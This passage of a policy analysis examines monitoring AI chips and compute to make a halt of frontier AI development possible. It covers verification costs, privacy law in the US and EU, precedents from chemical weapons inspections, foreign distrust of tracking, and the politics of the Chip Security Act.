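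The difference is smaller for served models but applies to far more work. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips serving users for a month, recomputing 0.1% of the records took 7,200 chip-hours, or about $22,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Proofs that took 50 times as long would need 360,000 chip-hours, or 5% of the cluster's capacity. They would cost about $1.1 million, by far the largest expense in a light monitoring system.

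Sealed recomputation needs much less computing than proofs, but someone has to build and guard the facility. Confidential computing requires no new building, but it slows every protected job and depends on the chip's maker. Commitments are the cheapest, but the regulator must choose between seeing more of the customers' records and being less sure.

A regulator could save money by using proofs only for jobs that involve personal data and sealed recomputation for everything else. It would then need a way to confirm which jobs involve personal data, because an operator could label a forbidden training run as medical research, hoping to face fewer checks.

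## What limits how governments could use the records?

A year of usage records from a large cluster would help an authority enforce a halt, but it would also help a rival time a product launch or a government put pressure on a company that had criticized it. Cryptography and sealed facilities can hide much of the underlying data. Somebody still has to hold the rest, and only institutions and laws can restrain the holder.

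### Who would hold them

| Holder | Risk of leaks | Risk of commercial misuse | Risk of political misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Many small targets, some badly protected | A cloud provider could exploit its tenants' data | Low, because officials have to ask for each record |
| Chipmaker | One large target | High, because it sells to the companies it monitors | Moderate, because its home government can compel it |
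| Certified third party | One large target | Low if it has no other business in the industry | Depends on who certifies and pays it |
| National regulator | One large target | Low, apart from leaks and staff who leave for industry jobs | High |
| International body | One target, attractive to spies | Low to moderate, since staff come from competing countries | Lower, if no single government controls it |

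If operators keep the records, one break-in exposes only one operator's customers. But operators can lose or falsify the records, and officials would need time to collect them from hundreds of companies once a halt began.

To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers that track locations. This is a good way to keep chipmakers from checking their own sales, but it does less to prevent political misuse, because BIS could threaten to decertify a company that refused an improper request. A Malaysian customer might also see little difference between BIS and a company it certifies.

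How governments could use the records depends heavily on whether the holder is willing to refuse requests. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about phone-location records, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson described how police investigating a robbery first sought more data on all 19 phones that Google had found near the scene. They settled for nine because Google insisted. Google has many lawyers and a reason to reassure its users, while a contractor whose only client is the government has much less reason to argue.

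Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralize information and power. Where a monitoring device could also enforce a rule, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The same idea could apply to opening records. An operator could keep its logs, a third party could hold the location data, and a regulator could hold only the hashes, so none of them could misuse the whole set alone. But in an emergency, the authority would need all three to cooperate.

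### American law on records held by others

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a judge's warrant. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court made a large exception known as the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips he had given the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. If the doctrine covers cloud records, customers have little constitutional basis for objecting when their provider gives those records to the government.

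The U.S. Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police had conducted a search when they obtained at least seven days of a suspect's location records from his phone company. These records reveal far more than bank slips, and people have little choice about sharing them because modern life requires a phone. The narrow decision left *Miller* and *Smith* in place and did not address other collection methods involving foreign affairs or national security. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the Court also expected subpoenas, which are easier to get than warrants, to be enough in most investigations.

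*Chatrie* extended this protection to two hours of location data held by Google. Six justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search, but only five shared the majority's reasoning, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026).

Neither reason for the exception fits AI chips well. Records of GPU use don't show where a person goes, and a company that rents 1,000 GPUs chooses its provider and negotiates a contract. Courts would therefore probably treat customer lists and usage readings more like bank records.

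Prompts are much closer to the emails and documents that *Chatrie* describes as belonging to the user even when Google stores them. But Pennsylvania's highest court has held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, as Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes. A question to a chatbot can resemble either a private letter or a search, and the Supreme Court has not decided which comparison applies.

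Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the sixth vote in *Chatrie*, would ask instead whether the records are a person's "papers" or "effects". This approach could help companies because a developer has a strong claim that its training data and weights are its own papers, though its claim to temperature readings that Nvidia's software produced is weaker.

Tracking chips inside the United States could also count as a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Court held that police searched a car by attaching a GPS tracker to it, and a chip's owner could argue that a mandatory tracker in the chip is similar. The tracker's low precision might not help the government, since *Chatrie* repeats an older rule that even a search that reveals very little is still a search. The Chip Security Act mostly avoids this problem because the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners' property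 abroad.

### Review before a penalty

An operator has its own rights, even where its customers have none. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests for 90 days and show it to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), five of the nine justices struck down the inspection rule because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. The Court did not question the duty to keep the register. It indicated that an administrative subpoena, which an official can issue without probable cause, would be enough if the owner could contest it.

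A cloud provider's customer list is much like a hotel register. Under *Patel*, a law could probably require a provider to keep the list, but could not punish the provider on the spot for refusing to hand it over. The Court applies a looser standard to "closely regulated" industries, but by the time of *Patel* it had recognized only four in 45 years, including liquor sales. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, reads *Patel* as narrowing this exception further, so data centers probably wouldn't qualify.

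An operator could alter its records while review is pending. The Court rejected this argument when Los Angeles made it, replying that officers could get a warrant without telling the owner, or guard the register until a hearing. Sealed logs would give similar protection, because an operator could not change them unnoticed. In an emergency, officials might be able to search first and justify the search afterwards.

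Continuous telemetry is harder to fit into this framework because the operator has no separate demand to contest, though it could still challenge the underlying rule in court. American power plants offer a precedent. Many have had to measure their emissions continuously and report them to the government since the 1990s, but those readings don't reveal what the plants' customers are doing.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 adds protections for customer data held by companies that offer storage or processing to the public. The government can get basic subscriber details with a subpoena. It can get other customer records with a court order, which requires reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. It usually needs a warrant for the contents of customers' files or messages.

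The Act generally stops providers from volunteering customer records to the government, but lets them give non-content records to private companies. A cloud provider could therefore send usage readings to Nvidia or to CSET's third party more easily than to BIS. If the third party then passed everything to BIS, a court might decide that the third party had been acting for the government. Congress could settle this by writing an exception into a monitoring law. The Act would not protect a developer that uses its own data center only for itself.

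### European law

European law has separate rules for personal data and business secrets. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. Anyone holding such information must have a stated purpose, collect only what that purpose requires, and delete the data when they are no longer needed. These rules cover the name of a startup's owner or a user's prompt, but usually not a chip's power draw.

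A legal duty is a valid reason to collect personal data only if it comes from EU or national law. A German neocloud that investigated its customers' owners because of American export rules would need another justification, such as its legitimate interest in buying chips.

The EU's Court of Justice has been strict about broad data collection. In 2014 it struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for at least six months. It later allowed such retention only for limited periods and in response to a serious threat to national security. In 2022 it ended the general public's right to look up companies' beneficial owners. A register of large compute customers that only a regulator could read would probably be allowed under these rulings, but a duty to store every chatbot user's prompts for a year probably would not.

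The Trade Secrets Directive protects valuable information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, but it allows laws that require disclosure to public authorities. The EU's AI Act is one such law. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 operations, and the Commission must keep the developer's trade secrets confidential.

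Demands from the US government are more difficult. Under the EU's Data Act, cloud providers must try to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law. It is unclear how this rule applies when a neocloud sends telemetry to Nvidia under a contract and Nvidia uses it to help BIS with an audit.

| Level | United States | European Union | Main untested point |
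|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Location | Probably allowed, especially for exported chips | Mostly allowed, since few personal data are involved | Whether a mandatory tracker in a chip at an American site is a search |
| 2. Users | Record-keeping allowed; demands need a chance of review | Allowed under EU or national law, with limits on access and storage | Whether American rules can justify collecting Europeans' names |
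| 3. Telemetry | Probably allowed if Congress requires it | Allowed, with protection for trade secrets | Whether a continuous feed leaves enough room for review |
| 4. Workload verification | Contents usually need a warrant | Hard to justify for all users, easier for a small sample | Whether an automatic check that no person reads is a search |

### State "right to compute" laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, requires any state restriction on people's lawful use of computing resources to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire, have proposed similar measures.

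Such a law cannot block a federal monitoring system, because federal law overrides state law. It could stop Montana from creating its own system. A licensing rule would clearly count as a restriction on using chips, but a duty to report where they are may not. Preventing a catastrophe is presumably a compelling interest, but a state would find it much easier to defend a narrow rule for clusters of 10,000 chips than one that started at 16 chips. The federal government also cannot force state officials to carry out its programs, so it might have to send its own inspectors to Montana.

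### Lessons from chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for inspecting private industry without taking its secrets. It has been in force since 1997, and nearly every country has joined it. Companies declare their work with chemicals that could be used in weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations.

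The duties depend on the chemical and the amount. For some common industrial chemicals, a plant has to declare production only if it exceeds 30 tonnes a year, and it can give a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. A data center could similarly declare that it has between 1,000 and 10,000 chips. That would give an authority enough information to plan for a halt without revealing to competitors exactly how fast the owner is expanding.

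During an inspection, "managed access" lets a plant protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Staff can remove papers, cover equipment and let inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing every room. Inspectors can also set their instruments to recognize only chemicals relevant to the treaty. Similarly, a sealed facility for checking workloads would report only whether a job passed.

OPCW staff must sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a special commission handles disputes between countries over leaks. But the Convention exempts the organization from liability if an employee reveals a secret. American law partly makes up for this by letting companies sue the US government for some of the harm that inspectors cause.

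Congress also set warrant rules in advance to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. If an American plant refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. For a "challenge inspection", which another country can request if it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so it is uncertain how well the warrant process would work under time pressure. American law also forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. An AI agreement could copy this rule by keeping the sealed checking facility in the country under inspection.

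The reporting thresholds, ranges, secrecy agreements and warrant rules would transfer fairly easily to data centers, but managed access would not. It lets a chemical plant log off its computers and cover its screens, whereas an inspector at a data center has come to check the computers. Chemicals also tend to leave traces, while a training run may leave none after the operator deletes its files. An inspector who learns a chemical recipe still needs a factory to use it, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. The Convention is therefore a much better template for declarations and occasional visits than for recomputing jobs.

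### Would monitoring spread to other purposes?

No government has built monitoring for a halt, so the evidence about how its uses might expand comes from similar systems. Google created Location History to help people remember where they had been and to improve its apps. According to *Chatrie*, police first sent Google a warrant for the location data of everyone near a crime scene in 2016. Google received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

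Chip tracking has also expanded quickly. Nvidia first offered Fleet Intelligence as a performance tool, according to Infobae, and less than a year later announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use it. IAPS suggested in 2024 that regulators might one day use location data to lock or slow chips remotely, if the chips had further mechanisms built in. The license check that Representative Foster plans to propose in 2027 would be a step toward that.

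Record-keeping can expand without a new law. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told cloud providers to keep Chinese customers below half of their business on new contracts. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) says that salespeople gave this instruction verbally and that Nvidia has not confirmed it. If the report is accurate, providers now have to keep a new kind of record about their customers because a supplier told them to limit their Chinese business.

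These examples make it likely that officials would find new uses for halt records, but they are weaker evidence that officials would abuse the records. Each step in chip tracking served roughly the same goal of keeping advanced computing from China, and none involved using the data to collect taxes or punish critics.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | The law lists the permitted uses and penalizes all others | A phrase like "national security" can cover almost anything, and a later law can add uses |
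| Deletion date | The holder erases records after a fixed period | Copies may survive, and investigators may need the old data |
| Audit log | Every search leaves an entry that an outsider reviews | It reveals misuse only afterwards, and only if the outsider has the power to act |
| Sunset clause | The law expires unless legislators renew it | Renewal can become routine, or a deadlock can end the program by accident |

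A halt makes some of these weaknesses worse. Deleting all records after 90 days would erase those from the start of a four-month training run before the run ended. A better rule might be to delete the minute-by-minute readings early and keep daily totals for a year, since the totals are enough to estimate a run's size.

Sunset clauses have let some government powers last too long and others end too soon. Congress repeatedly extended the part of the Patriot Act that the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and it did not lapse until 2020. In 2023, Congress failed to renew a program for protecting dangerous chemical plants from terrorists, and federal inspectors lost their authority. A similar lapse in compute monitoring could leave officials without a current list of data centers when they needed one.

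Google adopted a stronger safeguard in July 2025, when it moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices. Google says it can no longer answer warrants that seek location data on everyone near a crime scene. A halt authority couldn't give up access completely, but leaving sealed logs with operators would provide part of the same protection.

### Would foreign customers see a backdoor?

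China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. The regulator was reacting partly to American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and urged American policymakers not to require them, calling such features a "gift" to hackers, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025).

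Nvidia compared a built-in kill switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s device that let the US government decode private calls. The CAIS Action Fund rejects this comparison for location checks, which cannot read what a chip is computing. It adds that companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. It is right on the narrow point that location checks are not a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden way around security controls, while a publicly documented location check is not hidden and gives no access to the data.

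But customers may reasonably worry about later changes. In 2025, Nvidia argued that phone-finding features differed from kill switches because they were optional and under the user's control, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. Fleet Intelligence was also optional and under the user's control until Nvidia decided to make it compulsory for foreign neoclouds. heise online's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers* describes a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that officials had secretly put trackers in some servers. If the report is true, foreign buyers have good reason to doubt official assurances.

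China's actions are harder to interpret than its complaints. It has barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, but The Vanguard USA attributes this to support for domestic suppliers. In January 2026, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. It probably would not have done so if it were convinced that American chips were dangerous, although it may have decided that its need for computing outweighed the risk.

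There is less evidence about customers elsewhere. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace's *Should the U.S. put location trackers on AI chips?* that many buyers would "rightly" be uncomfortable with tracking. He argued that making American AI harder to obtain increases the incentive to invest in local alternatives. This prediction is plausible, and Nvidia's new requirement will be its first large test.

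The safeguards against expansion would help less with foreign distrust. A customer in Jakarta can't easily enforce an American purpose limit or confirm that a server in California has deleted the customer's data. A sunset clause can end a legal duty without removing the mechanism from chips already sold. Audit logs are more promising if customers can see every request for their records, but customers would have to trust that the logs are complete. Publishing the source code and letting the customer's government run some of the landmark servers would also help, although neither would reveal a secret change to a chip's firmware.

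An off switch would give foreign customers good reason to suspect that monitoring could lead to control. Washington could promise never to use chip records to stop anyone's computing, but the records would then lose much of their value for a halt. Refusing to make that promise would confirm the suspicion. Governments could avoid this dilemma by sharing control through an international body, but rival governments would have to agree on one before it could hold any records.

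## Are the running costs the main political obstacle to halt readiness?

Chipmakers, cloud providers and their trade groups have complained about the cost of nearly every monitoring measure described so far. Even if these complaints are sincere, cost may not be what stops governments from acting, and some measures have advanced despite strong industry opposition. Testing whether cost is the main obstacle requires comparing it with the other reasons people oppose an off switch.

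### Why costs might decide the matter

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Monitoring fits this pattern. In the earlier example, a light system cost the owners of the 940 largest clusters about $480 million a year, or about $510,000 per cluster, which gives them good reason to hire lobbyists. Everyone would benefit from being able to halt dangerous AI development, so nobody apart from a few nonprofits has a special reason to pay for a campaign for it.

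The timing also favors opponents. If the chance of a halt were 2% a year, monitoring would run for 50 years on average before anyone used it, but operators would pay from the first year. A member of the House of Representatives would have about a 4% chance of seeing the system used during a two-year term.

Chipmakers may object most to losing business. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an article by a former congressman, compares the Chip Security Act and two related bills to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He fears that chip buyers will also buy elsewhere, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

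The satellite case is a reasonable warning about export rules in general, but the Huawei figures are weak evidence about the effects of tracking. China's chipmakers grew while the United States was restricting which chips Nvidia could sell there, whereas customers can still buy a chip that is tracked.

### Four other reasons to oppose readiness

A legislator who tried to weigh everything would support readiness if

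*q* × *B* > *C* + *r* × *L* + *A*

Here *q* is the chance that the world will need a halt, *B* is the benefit of being able to carry one out, and *C* is the running cost of monitoring, including lost privacy. The other terms on the same side as *C* are *rL*, the added chance of an unnecessary halt (*r*) times the loss it would cause (*L*), and *A*, the expected harm from officials who abuse their new powers. Nobody can measure most of these quantities, but each rival explanation amounts to a claim about one of them. Lowering *C* changes the outcome only if the two sides are already close.

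**Rivalry with China** makes *L* larger, because a halt that only Americans obeyed would give China the lead. It also explains why someone might want to track chips but never stop them, since a country in a race has good reason to keep its best chips away from its rival and little reason to build a way to halt its own. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said of the Chip Security Act that "this is about winning the AI Arms Race" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

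**Disbelief in the risk** makes *q* close to zero. Someone who thinks that frontier AI cannot cause a catastrophe would see no benefit in an off switch, even a free one. Barnett and Scher try to appeal to such people by arguing that the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other national security threats. This might persuade officials to accept the monitoring, but not necessarily the authority to halt.

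**Fear of concentrated power** raises *A*. Some people who support MIRI's goals share this fear. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war, misuse and loss of control under their own preferred plan as low, but the risk of a bad "lock-in", such as a stable authoritarian world government, as medium.

**The belief that readiness makes a halt more likely** raises *r*, and for a large operator this could easily matter more than the monitoring bill. The operator with 100,000 chips in the earlier example had computing worth $2.63 billion a year, and light monitoring cost it $3.9 million. If a halt would cost it a year's revenue, a rise of 0.15 percentage points in the yearly chance of a halt would create an expected loss equal to that bill. Under the most expensive system, which cost $104 million, the chance would have to rise by about four points. A large operator facing light monitoring therefore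 probably has more reason to worry about a higher chance of a halt than about the bill, while one facing full workload verification might reasonably worry more about the bill.

### What would tell these explanations apart

If running costs are the main obstacle, expensive measures should fail more often than cheap ones, and opposition should shrink when sponsors make a measure cheaper. If the main obstacle is opposition to a halt itself, opponents would be expected to target measures that create the power to impose one, rather than the most expensive measures.

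Opponents' lobbying demands are better evidence of their motives than their public complaints. A company that fears a halt may prefer to complain about paperwork, because legislators are more likely to sympathize. But a company that mainly cares about paperwork should ask for longer deadlines and cheaper methods, whereas one that fears control should ask Congress to remove any power to impose a halt. Complaints about cost could also hide a wish to protect sales to smugglers. The CAIS Action Fund argues that chip companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up, so good tracking would lose them those sales.

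A survey experiment could test the public's view more directly. Researchers could describe chip monitoring to three random groups of voters, also telling the second group what it would cost and the third that it would let the government halt AI development. If support fell more in the second group than in the third, compared with the first group, that would favor the cost explanation.

### How the Chip Security Act gained support

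The Act's progress is hard to explain if costs are decisive. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of the bill's House sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote instead, but the bill clearly had support from both parties.

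By November, the Senate's version of the defense bill included the Act, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both wanted chip restrictions in the final bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to approve adding the Act, Eastland reported.

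The full House passed its own defense bill by only 219–206 in July, but MeriTalk describes this as a largely party-line vote on the whole package, so it is weak evidence of members' views on tracking chips.

The bill did become less burdensome as it was revised. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the House defense bill in June, would allow a year to put tracking in place, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. It would not direct the Commerce Department to mandate location checks that need physical changes to a chip. The Department would first have to study the costs, and could later waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they put an undue burden on American competitiveness. Rehman assumes that industry pressure produced the longer deadlines, which seems likely.

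Sponsors also removed most of the provisions that would have helped to stop a chip. An earlier bill would have had the Department assess mechanisms to verify a chip's workload, slow the chip down or shut it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Huizenga's June text names none of these mechanisms for study. It states that nothing in the Act directs the Department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

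The Act's supporters sometimes overstate this exclusion. The CAIS Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the June wording only says that the Act does not require the Department to mandate them. It also does not change the Department's other enforcement powers. A future administration could try to require a kill switch under those powers, although it would probably face a lawsuit.

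The June text would let the Department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip the Act covers. For those chips, the record would provide most of what a halt order would need from the first two levels of monitoring. Legislators who were comfortable with such a record still took care to disclaim a kill switch, which supports the view that people object more to the power to shut chips down than to monitoring.

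However, sponsors may also have excluded kill switches in the disclaimer to protect chip sales, because foreign customers worry about American backdoors. If so, Congress was responding partly to lost business, which is one of the running costs.

The exclusion didn't win over the industry's allies either. The Townhall article, published in November, almost five months after Huizenga offered his text, still objected to the Act's cost, its untested technology and the sales that companies might lose. These opponents seem to object to the burden of monitoring itself, even when no halt is expected.

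But the burden didn't stop the bill once its supporters had a popular reason to pass it. A week before the committee's vote, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia chips to China. A letter from Senator Cotton's office (2026) describes how the alleged smugglers used hair dryers to remove labels from real servers, then stuck the labels on dummies to fool auditors. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive, then returned 11 days later. The two cases made smuggling look like a bigger problem, so more legislators thought tracking was worth the cost, even though neither case made it cheaper.

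Halt readiness has no such motive behind it yet. Even though the Act succeeded, the same costs might defeat a measure that fewer legislators wanted.

### Do costlier measures fail more often?

The table compares the Act with six other measures. The ratings of burden are rough judgments based on the costs in earlier sections.

| Measure | Running burden | Who bears most of it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
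| Reports on large clusters, 2023–24 | Low | A handful of owners in the United States | Ended when Trump revoked Biden's order |
| Cloud identity checks, 2024 | High for small resellers | American cloud companies | Never became final |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | High | Exporters and foreign buyers | The government never enforced it, then rescinded it |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Little monitoring, but lost sales | Chipmakers | Congress dropped it from the defense bill |
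| Stop Stealing our Chips Act, 2026 | Very low | BIS | Passed the Senate |
| Chip Security Act, 2025–26 | Low to moderate | Chipmakers and foreign data centers | Cleared for the defense bill, but not law as of December 4 |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | High | Suppliers and foreign data centers | In force since November 19 |

The cheapest measure, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would cost honest companies almost nothing. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes it as a program that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports. The Senate passed it as a separate bill, while the Chip Security Act has had to be attached to a defense bill that Congress passes every year. Two of the three high-burden measures failed, which also fits the cost explanation.

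The comparison is much less convincing once party politics are considered. All three measures from the Biden administration failed, whatever they cost. The reports on large clusters would have been cheap, and they were the closest thing to domestic monitoring for a halt, but they ended because Trump revoked the whole order they were based on. Their low cost did not prevent this, though the revocation does not show that anyone rejected the reports on their merits.

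A closer comparison, between the AI Diffusion Rule and the 2026 remote-access rule, is evidence against costs being the main obstacle. WilmerHale describes the Diffusion Rule as an attempt to manage how computing power spread around the world. It would have allowed much larger exports without a license than the 2026 rule's threshold for remote access, yet only the 2026 rule took effect. The important difference seems to be that the Diffusion Rule limited sales to many friendly countries, while the remote-access rule targets companies based in China and other restricted countries.

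The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China. It required little monitoring, but it threatened Nvidia's sales. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got the act removed from the defense bill in 2025. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, claims the company spent $5 million on the campaign.

His next bill, the AI Overwatch Act, goes further by blocking sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. A House committee approved it 42–2 early in 2026 over the opposition of the White House adviser David Sacks, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. In December it passed the same final stage as the Chip Security Act. The restriction on sales had become stricter, but Nvidia had lost much of its influence. Nvidia had also told investors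 to expect no revenue from China, so it may have had less to defend.

### Why export controls are a poor guide to domestic monitoring

Most of the surviving measures place their burden on companies outside the United States. Data center operators in Malaysia, for example, have no vote in American elections and no representative in Congress. Huizenga's June text even states that the Act's requirements do not apply to chips in the United States, so a legislator could vote for it without requiring any American cloud customer to disclose anything.

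Monitoring for a halt would have to include domestic data centers, whose owners employ voters and pay local taxes. The costs per chip might be similar to those under the Chip Security Act, but the people paying them would have far more political influence. The simplest argument for export controls, that they keep American technology from a rival, also wouldn't apply. Even a unanimous vote for the Act therefore gives little idea of how Congress would vote on a domestic version.

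A law that Trump signed on December 3 offers some evidence from the United States. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that new data centers will need plans to pay for any increase in electricity demand or to build their own power supply. This could easily cost more than light monitoring. For example, if a data center with 100,000 chips draws 130 megawatts, raising its power costs by $10 per megawatt-hour would add about $11.4 million a year, almost three times the $3.9 million for light monitoring.

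The technology industry welcomed the law anyway because it also speeds up construction permits and limits lawsuits. So Congress can impose substantial running costs on domestic data centers if voters care about the problem and the owners get something valuable in return. A monitoring law could include a similar bargain, such as faster permits for sites that install the equipment during construction.

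The same law shows that Washington is far from wanting a halt. The White House presented it as a way to build more data centers and compete with China. An official who wants to double the number of AI chips in the country might agree to count them, but is unlikely to want a plan to stop their use.

### What companies, officials and voters said in 2026

Some frontier developers now say they would accept both outside monitoring and a slower pace. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on the speed of development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Because a halt could take away these companies' main business, their position is some evidence that fear of restraint does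 not explain all the opposition to readiness. The evidence is limited, because a company can support a pace that it helps to set and still oppose a halt mechanism that only the government controls. Accepting evaluators who test models is also quite different from accepting a register of chips.

President Trump took nearly the opposite position, saying in September that the country was not going to put on brakes. A few days later, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Auditors cost money, so the accord suggests that the White House objected more to compulsory limits than to the expense of oversight.

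The administration has also been fairly friendly to location checks. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for the government to explore them, Transformer reported. By November 2026 it had given advice on the three chip bills but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times. The conservative Heritage Foundation also backs the Chip Security Act, and its article on the Act links to another titled *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)*. Both the administration and the foundation seem willing to support monitoring for export control while rejecting a halt, as the rival explanation predicts.

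Nvidia's position has changed the most. TecnoAndroid reports that, besides requiring foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, the company now supports efforts in Congress to put the remote-access rule into law. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that the tool is free and that Nvidia plans to apply the rule worldwide. Nvidia would be unlikely to support making these checks permanent if it found them ruinous. However, it took this position just before Huang testified to Congress, and it may also want a clear law that binds its competitors instead of a rule that a court could strike down.

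The next Congress may be more open to giving the government power to stop AI. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus led by members of both parties. They also describe a proposal from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The proposal would not cover the training runs that a compute halt would target, and the group may not represent the companies that would pay for monitoring. Still, it shows that some business leaders will openly support a power to stop AI.

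Polling has so far provided little evidence on this question. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Those voters may have wanted a pause, but they may equally have been worried about jobs or electricity bills. Pollsters would have to ask separately about monitoring chips and halting development to find out whether voters oppose the monitoring, the halt or both.

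### A different answer for each level of monitoring

Running costs are probably not the main obstacle to tracking chips' locations. A location network costs very little per chip, and Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips despite the industry's complaints. The threat of lost foreign sales would not apply to chips that stay in the United States. Domestic tracking lacks a purpose that most legislators accept, and even cheaper pings would do little to change that.

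Huizenga's text would give the Commerce Department 210 days after the Act becomes law to report to Congress on its assessment of tracking methods, including their costs. If the Department found that the costs were low and chipmakers then dropped their opposition, the cost explanation would be more plausible than it is now.

For users, the answer depends on the threshold. Cost was a good reason to oppose the broad 2024 proposal, but a poor reason to reject a check that begins at 758 H100s. If a government later lowered the threshold to 16 chips, costs and privacy could become the main obstacle.

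For telemetry, the risk of exposing confidential information is a larger political problem than the expense. Concern about confidentiality is hard to distinguish from fear of a halt, because the developers with the most to hide are usually those that a halt would stop. If other large customers with no frontier models, such as drug companies and banks, fought a telemetry rule as hard as AI developers did, confidentiality would be the more likely reason.

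The claim that running costs are the main political obstacle is most plausible for workload verification, which could be very expensive and expose a lot of information about customers. Even a legislator who wanted a halt might refuse to impose full verification on every large data center in ordinary times.

No legislature has voted on such a system, though, so there is little political evidence. The earlier chip security bill only asked the government to assess workload verification, and its sponsors removed even that along with the kill switch, so it is impossible to tell which worried them more. A working trial that reduced the cost and kept customers' data sealed would help answer the question. If operators still refused to take part, they would probably be objecting to the halt itself.
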